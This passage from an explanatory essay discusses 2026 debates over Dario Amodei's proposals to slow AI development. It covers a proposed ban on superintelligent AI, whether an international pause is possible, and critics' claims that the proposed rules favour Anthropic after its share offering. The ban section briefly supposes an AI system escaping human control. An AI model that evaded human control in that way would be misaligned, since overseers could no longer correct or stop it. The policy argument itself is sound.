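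### The case for a ban

Other politicians thought Amodei was asking for too little. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar's response to the second essay: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. If such a system could escape control, waiting 90 days to build it would only postpone the disaster.

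Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason is strong against a ban that covered only the United States, but it has no force against a ban that China also obeyed.

Zvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, China is the real obstacle, and the United States should be working hard to reach the top of his four levels. If he would not, competition with China matters less to his position than it appears, because the other two reasons would keep Anthropic building anyway. Amodei has not answered. He also has not said what evidence would convince him that AI could no longer be built safely, which makes his promise to stop hard to rely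 on.

The two approaches are more alike in practice than in principle. To enforce a ban on AI that humans cannot control, a regulator would have to test models before companies used them and be able to stop training. Amodei's second and fifth principles would create those powers. The approaches still differ on who sets the limit and whether a company that improves its safety work may exceed it.

### The essays and the share offering

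Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the first essay, and had just sold them when he published the second. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But a slowdown favors whoever is ahead when it starts, and Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf also objected to letting the industry police itself.

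Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) made a harsher accusation after the offering, which it said had valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. It claimed that the proposed rules would hand control of American AI to auditors and institutions with financial or personal ties to the company. Le Pogam similarly argued that rules for companies that can afford armies of lawyers would let the incumbents write the rules and keep others out. Amodei's proposed exemption for smaller companies only partly answers this objection, because a small company would face the full costs of the rules once it became good enough to compete with Anthropic.

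Amodei agrees with the critics about self-regulation. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote in the second essay, and his principles would let a regulator block Anthropic's models too. Making auditors independent of every company they inspect would best answer the criticism about them, but he has not yet spelled this out.

The timing proves little. He had warned about these dangers for a decade, and the attack on Hugging Face gave him a reason to speak in September whether or not a share sale was coming. A company that cared only about its share price would not usually announce a delay to its next product within days of going public. However, Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares, which had briefly fallen below their offering price of $83, rose about 8% in early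 trading on the news. One morning's trading can have many causes, but the rise suggests that shareholders thought a six-week delay was tolerable or expected regulation to help Anthropic. Neither shareholders nor critics have yet seen how the company acts when a delay clearly loses it customers.
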